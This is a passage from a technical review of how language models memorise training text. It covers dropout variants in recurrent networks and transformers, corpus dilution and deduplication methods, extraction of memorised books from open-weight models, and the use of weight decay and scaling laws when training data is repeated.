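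Dropout worked best of the single methods. It could considerably reduce the fit to random labels while hardly affecting accuracy on real images. Combining it with adversarial training, which adds images altered to mislead the network, worked even better.

A likely reason is that thousands of dog pictures reinforce the same pattern under thousands of different masks, while only one image reinforces each random label. Networks also tend to learn patterns first. When Arpit and colleagues gave a fraction of the training images random labels, accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network memorised the rest. Dropout slows memorising more than it slows generalising, and the relative speed of the two may also explain grokking. Because dropout's effect is on speed, long enough training may undo it.

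These were image classifiers, and a random label is a much simpler thing to store than a paragraph. (In another experiment on images, *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) tied certain units to particular training examples, so that removing those units later removed much of the memorisation.)

### Protecting the memory of a recurrent network

Before transformers, most neural sequence models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and passes a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. This state holds everything the network retains about the earlier text. The most common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), stores information in memory cells. At each step, a cell keeps a fraction of its old value and adds something new, so it can hold a piece of information, such as whether a quotation is still open, over many words.

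Ordinary dropout on these cells would destroy the memory. Suppose the program draws a fresh mask at every step and keeps each value with probability 0.8. A stored value survives ten steps with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and 50 steps with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.00001. Dropout also rescales the values it keeps, dividing them by 0.8 at each step, so a value that survived 50 steps would be 70,000 times too large.

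Semeniuta, Severyn and Barth (2016), in *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss*, showed the damage on an artificial task. An LSTM read a string of letters in which only two mattered, each an A or a B, and then had to report those two in order. With fresh masks on the memory cells and a dropout rate of 0.5, it solved 15-letter strings but needed 10 to 20 times as much training. On 30-letter strings it scored 25%, the same as guessing among the four possible answers. With one mask for the whole string, it learned its training strings perfectly but still scored 25% or less on new ones. This version of dropout rescales values at test time, and doing so at every step shrank the stored values almost to nothing.

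Zaremba and colleagues had avoided the problem by applying dropout only to the connections from one layer up to the next, not to the recurrent state. In a network with L layers, information from an earlier word then passes through L + 1 dropout masks on its way to a prediction, however many steps earlier the word came.

*Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* reports tests of dropout on the Penn Treebank, a benchmark with 929,000 words of training text. The best LSTM without dropout had a test perplexity of 114.5 and only 200 units per layer, because larger networks overfitted. With dropout, a network with 650 units per layer reached 82.7, and one with 1,500 reached 78.4. In a speech recognition test, dropout showed its typical trade-off, lowering accuracy on the training recordings from 71.6% to 69.4% but raising it on held-out recordings from 68.9% to 70.5%.

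Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a way to mask the recurrent connections too, by drawing one mask per sequence and reusing it at every step. A unit kept at the first step is kept at every later one, so with a keep probability of 0.8, its chance of being kept throughout is 0.8 however long the text is. The mask applies to the state as an input to the next step's calculations and not to the memory cells, which avoids the repeated rescaling. Semeniuta and colleagues confirmed that this variant solves their letter task.

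The idea of using one mask for a whole sequence came from a Bayesian view of dropout, in which each mask stands for a random draw of the network's weights. The network should process the whole sequence with one set of weights, so the mask should stay the same throughout. The same reasoning applies to the input words, so a mask that removes "the" from "the dog and the cat" removes both occurrences.

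With this method, Gal and Ghahramani's large model reached a perplexity of 75.2. Averaging its predictions over 1,000 random masks at test time improved this to 73.4. They had also tuned weight decay, which Zaremba and colleagues had not used, so these results may not be due to the new masks alone. The comparison between model sizes is more informative. Without regularisation, going from the medium model to the large one worsened perplexity from 121.7 to 127.4, whereas with their form of dropout it improved perplexity from 79.7 to 75.2.

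A third approach masks weights instead of activations. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, set half of the recurrent weights to zero at the start of each pass and kept them at zero for the whole sequence. Because the masking happens before the LSTM processes the sequence, it works with fast standard software that doesn't allow changes between steps. Their model reached a perplexity of 57.3.

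| Where dropout acts | Study | Penn Treebank test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Zaremba and colleagues | 114.5 |
| Connections between layers | Zaremba and colleagues | 78.4 |
| Also the recurrent state, with one mask per sequence | Gal and Ghahramani | 75.2 |
| Recurrent weights, along with other regularisers | Merity and colleagues | 57.3 |

The table records the benchmark's history and is not a controlled comparison, since Merity and colleagues changed many things at once, including the optimiser and the size of the word vectors. When they removed only the masking of recurrent weights, perplexity rose from 57.3 to 68.9, more than for any other single change. Removing only whole-word dropout raised it to 62.7, and removing only weight decay raised it to 61.0.

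Other variants brought smaller gains once a model already had dropout between its layers. Semeniuta and colleagues applied dropout only to the new information entering a memory cell, so it didn't erase what the cell already held. In a small LSTM, this improved perplexity from 125.2 to 96.8 alone, but only from 89.5 to 87.0 when added to ordinary dropout. *Zoneout* (2016) randomly keeps some of the state's old values instead of setting them to zero. It improved the perplexity of Zaremba and colleagues' large model from 78.4 to 77.4.

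### Dropout in transformers

Transformers don't have this problem, because their attention heads read earlier positions directly. The number of dropout masks between a word and a later prediction depends on the number of layers, not on how far apart they are in the text.

Dropout usually acts at two places within each layer. In the attention heads, it acts on the attention weights, which determine how much each earlier position contributes. If a head gives three earlier tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and dropout at a rate of 0.1 removes the first, the weights become 0, 0.33 and 0.11 for that step. In the feedforward layers, dropout acts on the activations between the layer's two weight matrices, as in Hinton and colleagues' original networks.

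Dropout rates have fallen steadily. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces them from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.3 in the original transformer and 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5. The developers of the later LLaMA models reported no dropout.

### Why large-scale pretraining abandoned it

The main reason is that the corpora grew. In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) used the same amount of computation to train a 45-million-parameter transformer for either ten passes over 45 million tokens or one pass over 450 million, each with no dropout and with a dropout rate of 0.1. The single-pass model without dropout took 20,000 training steps to match the best loss that ten passes achieved in 65,000, making it about 3.3 times as fast.

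In the single-pass runs, dropout only slowed training down, because its noise makes learning harder. When every batch of text is new, the training loss already measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, so there is no gap between training and validation loss for a regulariser to close.

Even with ten passes, whether dropout helped depended on the size of the model relative to the data. A model with 128 million parameters did best with a dropout rate of 0.1, but one with 18 million did best without dropout. Rates above 0.1 made every model worse.

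Liu, Bauer and Manning tested the practice on larger models and measured more than the loss. They trained BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, on a 10-billion-token sample of web text. They also trained two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on a deduplicated version of the Pile. They mainly compared training without dropout to training with a dropout rate of 0.1 for BERT and 0.3 for Pythia. They also tested a Pythia variant with "early dropout", which stops after the first 35% of training.

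The models without dropout did best on every measure. They had lower loss on held-out text, and the Pythia models were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. BERT without dropout was better at answering questions about a passage, but only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout also did worse than none. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 but still slowed learning. Liu, Bauer and Manning present these comparisons as curves, without exact scores. Their largest model is small by current standards, but the direction of the result agrees with Komatsuzaki's and with what developers of large models had already concluded in practice.

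They also tested how easily a fact stored in BERT can be changed. They assigned new answers to factual statements and checked whether the edited model gave the new answer when the statement was reworded. MEND, an editing method that computes a targeted change to the weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout (p < 0.0001). ReFT, which changes the activations and leaves the weights alone, worked equally well in models trained with and without dropout.

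Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, because the network cannot depend on any one unit being present. A change to the weights may then miss some of the copies. If this is right, dropout makes stored information more redundant without necessarily reducing how much the model stores, which would be a drawback when using it to prevent copying. However, the ReFT result does not support the idea, and the researchers did not count the copies directly.

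### When the model has to repeat its data

The argument against dropout depends on fresh text being plentiful. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, a study mainly about masking input tokens, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a transformer with 0.6 billion parameters on the same 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. Without dropout, its validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 28 epochs. Its accuracy on two test tasks began to fall only at about 30,000 steps, or 84 epochs.

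They then added dropout to either the attention heads or the feedforward layers, at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In the attention heads, a rate of 0.1 was enough to stop the validation loss from rising, but it barely improved accuracy on the tasks. In the feedforward layers, rates of 0.1 and 0.3 clearly improved both. A rate of 0.5 was too high.

With feedforward dropout at 0.1, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 46.83% to 51.30%. Every task improved, but nearly half of the average gain came from LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 44.05% to 56.63%.

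The attention result is a reason not to judge a regulariser by validation loss alone, since a flat curve did not mean a more capable model. Gao and colleagues do not establish why dropout works better in the feedforward layers. These layers may store most of what the model memorises, as Nguyen and colleagues found in their small transformers, in which case masking them may interfere with memorisation more directly. Testing this would require measuring extraction or planting canaries.

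### Random subword splitting

A related method adds randomness to how the text is divided into tokens. Many language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and merges frequent neighbours into longer pieces. BPE normally splits a word the same way every time. BPE dropout skips each merge with a small probability, so the model sees different token sequences for the same text. For example, "unhappily" might be split into "un" and "happily" in one epoch and into "unhapp" and "ily" in another.

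Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026), in *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, tested subword regularization on BERT models for six languages, trained on between 100 megabytes and about a gigabyte of text. They skipped 5% of merges in pretraining and 10% in fine-tuning. Using it in both phases usually gave the best results. When the fine-tuning set was small, using it only in fine-tuning could give worse results than not using it, possibly because unfamiliar splits then appeared too rarely for the model to learn from them. In their tests, many of the splits that best matched a word's meaningful parts came up less than 5% of the time. The gains from using it in both phases were largest when pretraining or fine-tuning text was scarce.

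## How do the size of the corpus and its duplicates affect copying?

Developers of large models could stop using dropout because a steady supply of new text has much the same effect. A passage that occurs once in the corpus contributes to a single update of the weights, in a batch that may hold millions of other tokens. Every later update adjusts the same weights to suit other text. Grammar and common facts recur in almost every batch, so training keeps reinforcing them, while any memory of the single passage tends to fade.

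A bigger corpus reduces copying of a passage only if the passage does not also appear more often. Web text contains a lot of repeated material, from licence notices to whole books, and a passage with a thousand copies contributes to a thousand training updates.

### Diluting a passage

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of corpus size by planting text in the training data. They trained eight main models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, with or without the planted text. The smaller corpus was a subset of the larger one. The planted text included 1,000-character excerpts from old books and recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, court records, chats and benchmark questions. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 documents that overlapped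 with the planted text, to keep these counts accurate.

The random choice matters because the passages that recur most in an ordinary corpus may also be the easiest to predict, which would make it impossible to tell whether a model reproduces a sentence because it was repeated or because it is simple. The planted text came to 79.9 million tokens, 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. This was too little to degrade the model overall, as heavy repetition can, and benchmark scores were about the same with and without it.

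When texts were inserted the same number of times, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the 500-billion-token corpus than from the smaller one on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues show this comparison mostly as curves, but they give some figures for the smaller corpus. In that corpus, 16 copies of an invented biography were enough for the model to pick out a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy, given the rest of the biography as context. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage noticeably lowered the loss, but the model began to reproduce passages word for word only at 16 copies.

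The training schedule helps to explain the difference. Each step used about 2.1 million tokens, so the shorter runs took 48,000 steps and the longer ones 238,500. A passage with 16 copies came up about every 3,000 steps in the shorter runs and every 15,000 in the longer ones. In both cases it contributed to 16 updates and made up the same share of each batch containing it, but the longer runs put more text between the copies and after the last one.

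The larger models again needed fewer copies. For models trained on 500 billion tokens, the table shows how well a test based only on the loss could tell planted text from similar text held out of training. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Copies in the corpus | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
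| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An 8-billion-parameter model that had never seen the planted text scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on the same comparisons, so the scores for single copies are indistinguishable from chance. In this experiment, 16 copies left about as clear a trace in the larger model as 64 did in a model one-eighth its size. A developer who enlarges the model along with the corpus loses part of the benefit of diluting the copies in more text.

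### Early text fades

Wei and colleagues also trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, including the planted text in only one half or one quarter of each run. The model given the text only in the first quarter showed no memorisation of it by the end of training, while the model given it only in the last quarter memorised more than a model given the same text throughout.

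In tests every 2,000 steps, the signs of memorisation for text with 256 copies grew as the copies arrived, peaked after the last one, and then declined as the model forgot the text. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by the start of the last quarter of training. Late copies were still memorised more strongly than early ones, probably because little text followed them and the small updates changed the weights less.

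Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text and placing it early in training. This requires the developer to know which text is sensitive and to keep copies of it out of the rest of the corpus. They also describe their tests as lower bounds on what the models memorised, so a better test may find traces of a passage that seems forgotten.

### How deduplication works

Deduplication reduces the number of copies directly. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) developed two complementary methods in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. One finds exact repeats of long strings, and the other finds documents that are nearly the same. Neither method can compare every pair of documents, because C4, one of the web collections the researchers cleaned, has 360 million documents and so about 65 quadrillion pairs.

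To find exact repeats, the program joins the whole corpus into one string and lists every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This list is called a suffix array. For the word "banana", the sorted entries are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The repeated string "ana" begins two neighbouring entries, and so does "na". Because sorting always puts repeats next to each other, the program can find them all in one pass by comparing each entry with the next. Lee and colleagues removed repeats of at least 50 tokens.

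Exact matching can miss pages generated from a template. For example, C4 contains airline pages that are identical except for the cities, dates and number of flights. To find these, the second method treats each document as a set of overlapping five-token runs. It measures the similarity of two documents with the Jaccard index, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. If each document has 100 runs and they share 80, the index is 80/120, or 0.67.

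MinHash estimates this index without comparing the full sets. A hash function gives every run an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. Two documents have the same smallest number if the run that produced it occurs in both, which happens with a probability equal to their Jaccard index. Repeating the procedure with different hash functions gives each document a list of numbers called its signature.

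Lee and colleagues used signatures of 9,000 numbers, divided into 450 groups of 20. The program flags two documents as possible duplicates if at least one whole group matches. For documents with Jaccard index s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

The formula gives a 99.5% chance of flagging a pair of documents with a similarity index of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and under 2% at 0.6, so the method separates close matches from looser ones fairly sharply. The program can find matching groups in a lookup table instead of comparing pairs. Lee and colleagues then checked each flagged pair and treated it as a duplicate if the number of token edits needed to turn one document into the other was less than a fifth of the longer document's length.

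Developers still use this method, now on a much larger scale. In *PUFFER*, Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) describe a version that compares each new batch of documents with everything already collected. Their company, Zyphra, has run it on more than 30 billion documents.

### What removing duplicates achieved

C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, yet Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence that occurred 61,036 times in its training text. They removed 7.18% of C4's tokens by exact matching. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, 19.4% of tokens belonged to exact repeats, partly because several sites carry the same news agency story.

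"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compares models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one epoch of training, the share of generated tokens that belonged to an exact 50-token match with the training data was 1.93% for the original corpus, 0.19% after approximate deduplication and 0.14% after exact deduplication. Although the deduplicated versions were smaller, perplexity on other text did not get worse, and in some tests it improved by up to 10%.

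Removing duplicates also made the validation loss more reliable. In the original C4, 4.6% of validation documents had a near-copy in the training text, so a model could score well on them by memorising. Developers who choose models by validation loss may therefore favour the ones that copy most.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) showed why a modest amount of cleaning had such a large effect. They counted how often 100-character sequences occurred in the training data and how often models reproduced them. The models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, produced a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If their output had matched the frequencies in the corpus, they would have produced it ten times as often.

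Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two models trained on C4, and the one trained without exact duplicates reproduced about a twentieth as much training text. Sequences that occurred only once in the training data were seldom generated, and tests for recognising which generated sequences came from that data did little better than chance on them. If the number of times a model generated a sequence grew with the cube of the number of copies in the training data, removing half the copies would cut it to an eighth.

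Most of these measurements used unprompted text from models that are small by current standards. The model trained on the original C4 was much more likely to copy when prompted. Given the first 32 tokens of a training document that had duplicates, it closely reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated text still copied these documents more often than unique ones, so Lee and colleagues suggested that stricter deduplication might be necessary.

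### Copies that the filters miss

A reworded or slightly altered copy can pass both filters. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether such copies reinforce one another. They made 100 invented sequences of 100 tokens and hid ten copies of each in a public-domain book. In some versions, they replaced a few tokens in nine of the ten copies. They trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on these books for one epoch, then used the model's loss to distinguish the hidden sequences from similar ones that were not in the training data.

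| What the model saw | Score (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

With four tokens replaced, the altered copies gave about nine tenths of the improvement that exact copies gave over a single copy. With about a third of the tokens replaced, they still gave more than a quarter of it. The model had evidently combined fragments from different versions. The experiment measured a small effect of fine-tuning, so it does not show that a user could extract the sequences.

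Replacements spread evenly through the sequence can leave no shared run of 50 tokens, so exact deduplication would keep all ten copies. Approximate matching would probably miss them too, even if each sequence were a separate document. Each replaced token appears in five of the sequence's 96 five-token runs, so four replacements change about 20 runs and reduce the Jaccard index to about 0.66. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a pair this similar has about a 9% chance of being flagged. If the copies are inside longer documents that otherwise differ, the index is close to zero.

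Near-copies are common in real corpora. Shilov and colleagues examined repeated sequences in the Pile and found that almost 30% also had at least one near-copy within four token replacements, while 10% had as many near-copies as exact ones. Counting only exact copies therefore underestimates how often the model was trained on some passages.

Full paraphrases have a different effect. Wei and colleagues trained further models on the smaller corpus after replacing the repeated biographies with differently worded versions. When the prompt gave the whole biography except for one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model chose that detail correctly 100% of the time if trained on exact copies and 89% if trained on paraphrases. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on many paraphrases was more accurate than the one trained on exact copies. Varied wording had made the facts easier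 to retrieve in a new context. Removing word-for-word duplicates therefore does not protect personal information that several pages state in different words.

Paraphrasing did not always help. Models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, did no better than chance on the original questions.

### Why famous books survive

Current models train on trillions of tokens, so any one book should have almost no influence on them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, using 200 books and 14 models with public weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of almost 200,000 titles that several of the models had trained on. Half were chosen at random, and the rest included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the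 Llama models.

They ran the exact probabilistic test at every tenth character of each book, using 50-token prompts and a threshold of 0.1%. Coverage is the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one extracted passage.

For most books, coverage was under 2%, even for the models that memorised most. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but it had memorised almost all of *1984* and 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The next table, which uses a stricter threshold of 1%, compares the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had trained on both books.

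| Model | Coverage of *Harry Potter* | Coverage of *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Cooper and colleagues then generated the whole of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. They prompted the model with the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and gave it no other text from the book except a heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. The output was nearly identical to the 304-page original, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

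As with the Pile, model size does not explain the differences between developers. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Some developers may not have trained on every book, but models of similar size differed even on books such as *Harry Potter*, whose full text was very probably in all of their training data. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to training choices but do not identify which ones.

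Repetition elsewhere in the corpus best explains the differences between books. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) also found in *Memorization* that the more popular a book was, the more of it they could extract from the Llama 3 70B models. They reconstructed almost all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens. Readers quote famous books, teachers post excerpts and websites host full copies, often in slightly different editions. Document-level matching will not connect a novel with an essay that quotes it, and small changes in spelling or punctuation can break up an exact match.

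Individual passages fit this explanation. The seven largest models in Cooper and colleagues' study all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines widely quoted online. The model Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce four short parts of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible.

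Popular books seem to be memorised more mainly because the corpus contains more copies of them, rather than through other effects of popularity, such as people discussing them more. For the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues planted passages from both popular and little-read books in the corpus and removed overlapping documents. At equal numbers of copies, popularity made no noticeable difference to memorisation in the 1-billion-parameter models and only a slight one in the 8-billion-parameter models.

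This also explains why a larger corpus need not dilute a famous book. The Hubble experiment held the number of copies fixed while the corpus grew, but a developer who collects ten times as much web text will probably also collect many more copies and quotations of *Harry Potter*. If those copies and quotations increase tenfold, the book's share of the updates stays the same. Newer Llama models typically memorised more of specific books than older ones of similar size, even though Llama 3.1 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Other aspects of training also changed between versions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the corpus.

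The results for books are also consistent with Morris and colleagues' finding that, in a large enough corpus without duplicates, extraction falls to the rate for unseen text. A famous novel occurs many times in a web corpus even after ordinary deduplication. *Sandman Slim*, which probably has few other copies, was almost impossible to extract.

It is less clear what would happen to unique text in a very large model. Morris and colleagues' models were far smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, and larger models need fewer copies to memorise a text. For *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts, so the model had stored much more of the book than the standard test showed. Training a model of that size on a fully deduplicated corpus would show whether a single copy is ever enough, but nobody in these studies did so.

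## Which regularisers work when the same text is used many times?

Deduplication removes the repeats that enter a corpus by accident, but developers also repeat text on purpose, because good text is running short. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by about 3%. The shortage is worse for mathematics, code and less widely spoken languages. GPT-3, released in 2020, was already trained on 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but less than one over its web crawl (Jha, Li and colleagues, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, 2026).

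### What repetition does to the loss

The usual rule of thumb comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They found that up to about four epochs over the same text are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, and that further epochs help less and less. To describe this, they counted repeated tokens at a discount. If a model makes one pass over U unique tokens and then R more, its training is worth

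U × [1 + c(1 − e^(−R/c))]

fresh tokens, where the constant c sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted this formula to their own models and obtained a c of about 7.75. With that value, four epochs count as 3.5 epochs of fresh text, sixteen count as 7.6, and no number of epochs counts as more than 8.75.

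Extra epochs can raise the validation loss, although under this formula their benefit can only shrink to zero. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, and its validation loss began to rise after enough epochs. Using larger models helped little. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a roughly tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. (Losses in this section use natural logarithms, so they are in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.) Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen the loss rise with extra epochs, but left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit.

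Lovelace and colleagues therefore added a separate penalty for overfitting. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. Their starting point was the Chinchilla law, a widely used formula published in 2022, in which the loss is a floor plus one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the data grow. The simplest version of their own formula is

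loss = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters and the other letters are fitted constants. The third term treats repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and the last one charges for the overfitting they cause. The charge rises with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique data. At ordinary settings P is about 0.023, so a model with 250 million parameters that makes eight passes over 200 million tokens pays 0.023 × 7 × 1.25, or about 0.20 nats. A more flexible version, in which each extra epoch does more damage than the last, puts the cost at 0.135. Even the simple version accounts for 95% of the variation in loss among multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the discount formula.

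Muennighoff and colleagues recommended spending extra computation on more epochs with a smaller model, whereas Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer epochs. The disagreement appears to come from the constants for single-epoch training, which Muennighoff and colleagues took from another group's experiments. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those runs, the figure rose to 99% and the recommendation reversed. They also trained the models that each formula recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and the larger of two computing budgets, the model recommended by Muennighoff and colleagues' discount formula had 950 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 19.34 after seven epochs. The model recommended by Lovelace and colleagues' formula had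 2.2 billion parameters and reached 17.73 after three epochs.

The number of epochs a model can tolerate therefore depends on its size, the amount of unique text and how strongly the developer regularises it, so four is not a fixed limit.

### Weight decay as forgetting

Most developers of language models apply weight decay, the slight shrinking of every weight at each step, as part of AdamW, the standard training algorithm. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, give its two updates, which combine into

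new weight = w − ηg − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg.

Here w is the old weight, η is the learning rate and λ is the decay. The term g is the direction in which recent batches have pushed the weight, scaled so that all weights move by similar amounts.

Each step multiplies what earlier updates contributed to the weight by 1 − ηλ, so after n steps about e^(−ηλn) of an update's contribution remains. The forgetting time, after which 37% remains, is 1/(ηλ) steps. At a learning rate η of 0.0003, it is about 33,000 steps with the usual decay λ of 0.1 and about 1,100 with a decay of 3. In a run of 10,000 steps at that constant rate, 74% of the first update's contribution would remain at the end with a decay of 0.1, and about 0.01% with a decay of 3.

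Weight decay shrinks both useful patterns and memorised passages. Nearly every later batch reinforces the patterns, but a memorised passage is reinforced only when it appears again, once per epoch. When data is repeated, the forgetting time therefore matters mainly relative to the length of an epoch.

Besides causing forgetting, weight decay changes how fast the model learns, because smaller weights make each update relatively larger. The forgetting time also depends on the learning rate, which developers usually lower during training. As the rate approaches zero, the forgetting time becomes very long, so the last updates stay almost intact.

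### How strong should the decay be?

Developers of language models have mostly used a weight decay of 0.1 since GPT-3. Kim and colleagues tested whether this suits repeated data by tuning the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for four model sizes, all trained on the same 200 million tokens. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the model with 150 million parameters and 1.6 for the one with 300 million. For the models with 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters it was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value.

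With these settings, larger models no longer overfitted, and the loss fell steadily with size, closely following 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula, a model of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model at the usual decay. Theoretical work on double descent predicts this kind of result, because well-tuned regularisation removes the peak in test error in simple regression models. All three settings had to be tuned for each size. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's best decay for all four models, the larger ones did not consistently improve on the smaller ones.

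The tuned settings imply very fast forgetting. Each step used 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so an epoch took about 800 steps. For the 300-million-parameter model, the best learning rate was 0.003, which with a decay of 1.6 gives a forgetting time of about 210 steps at the peak rate. By the time a passage was repeated, only about 2% of its previous update remained. The best run at the usual decay had a forgetting time of 10,000 steps, longer than its entire training. Consistent with this account, training and validation loss under strong decay fell slowly for most of the run and then quickly near the end, when the learning rate was low and the model could keep what it learned.

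Lovelace and colleagues measured the effect of weight decay on overfitting separately from its effect on learning. They repeated their experiments at four strengths of weight decay, with the same learning rate and batch size, and refitted the formula for each.

| Weight decay | Overfitting constant P | Loss floor E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
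| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant by about 70%, while switching from general web text to a more strictly filtered educational collection changed it by only 5%. But the floor on the loss rose with the decay, so a strongly regularised model does worse than a weakly regularised one when text is plentiful. By the fitted formulas, a model with 250 million parameters trained for one pass over 6 billion tokens would reach a loss of about 2.82 with a decay of 0.1 and 2.97 with 1.0.

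The best weight decay depends on how often the model reuses its text. With 250 million unique tokens and little computation, Lovelace and colleagues obtained perplexities of 23.38 with a decay of 0.1 and 22.93 with a decay of 1.0. With about three times the computation, the weaker decay gave 23.13, almost no improvement, while the stronger one gave 20.34. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their best decay rose with model size, fell as they added unique text, and stayed near 0.8 when the two grew in proportion.

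Han and colleagues measured overfitting more directly, as the gap between training and validation loss in finished OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the gap narrowed steadily as weight decay rose, but validation loss was lowest at a decay of 0.6. Stronger decay narrowed the gap further but made predictions worse on both training text and new text. With 140 tokens per parameter, the usual decay of 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss, 2.609, compared with 2.706 for a decay of 1.0.

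Validation loss was not enough to identify the best model for further training. After further training on reasoning tasks, the 140-token models pretrained with weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better than the one pretrained with 0.1. Han and colleagues suggest that strong weight decay makes a model easier to adapt, partly because the model organises information in a form that later training can use more directly.

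### Ensembles and distillation

Extra computation on a small corpus can also be used to train several models and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data, then averaged the models' log-probabilities for each next token and rescaled the result. This gives a geometric mean of the models' predictions, the same kind of average that dropout approximates within one network.

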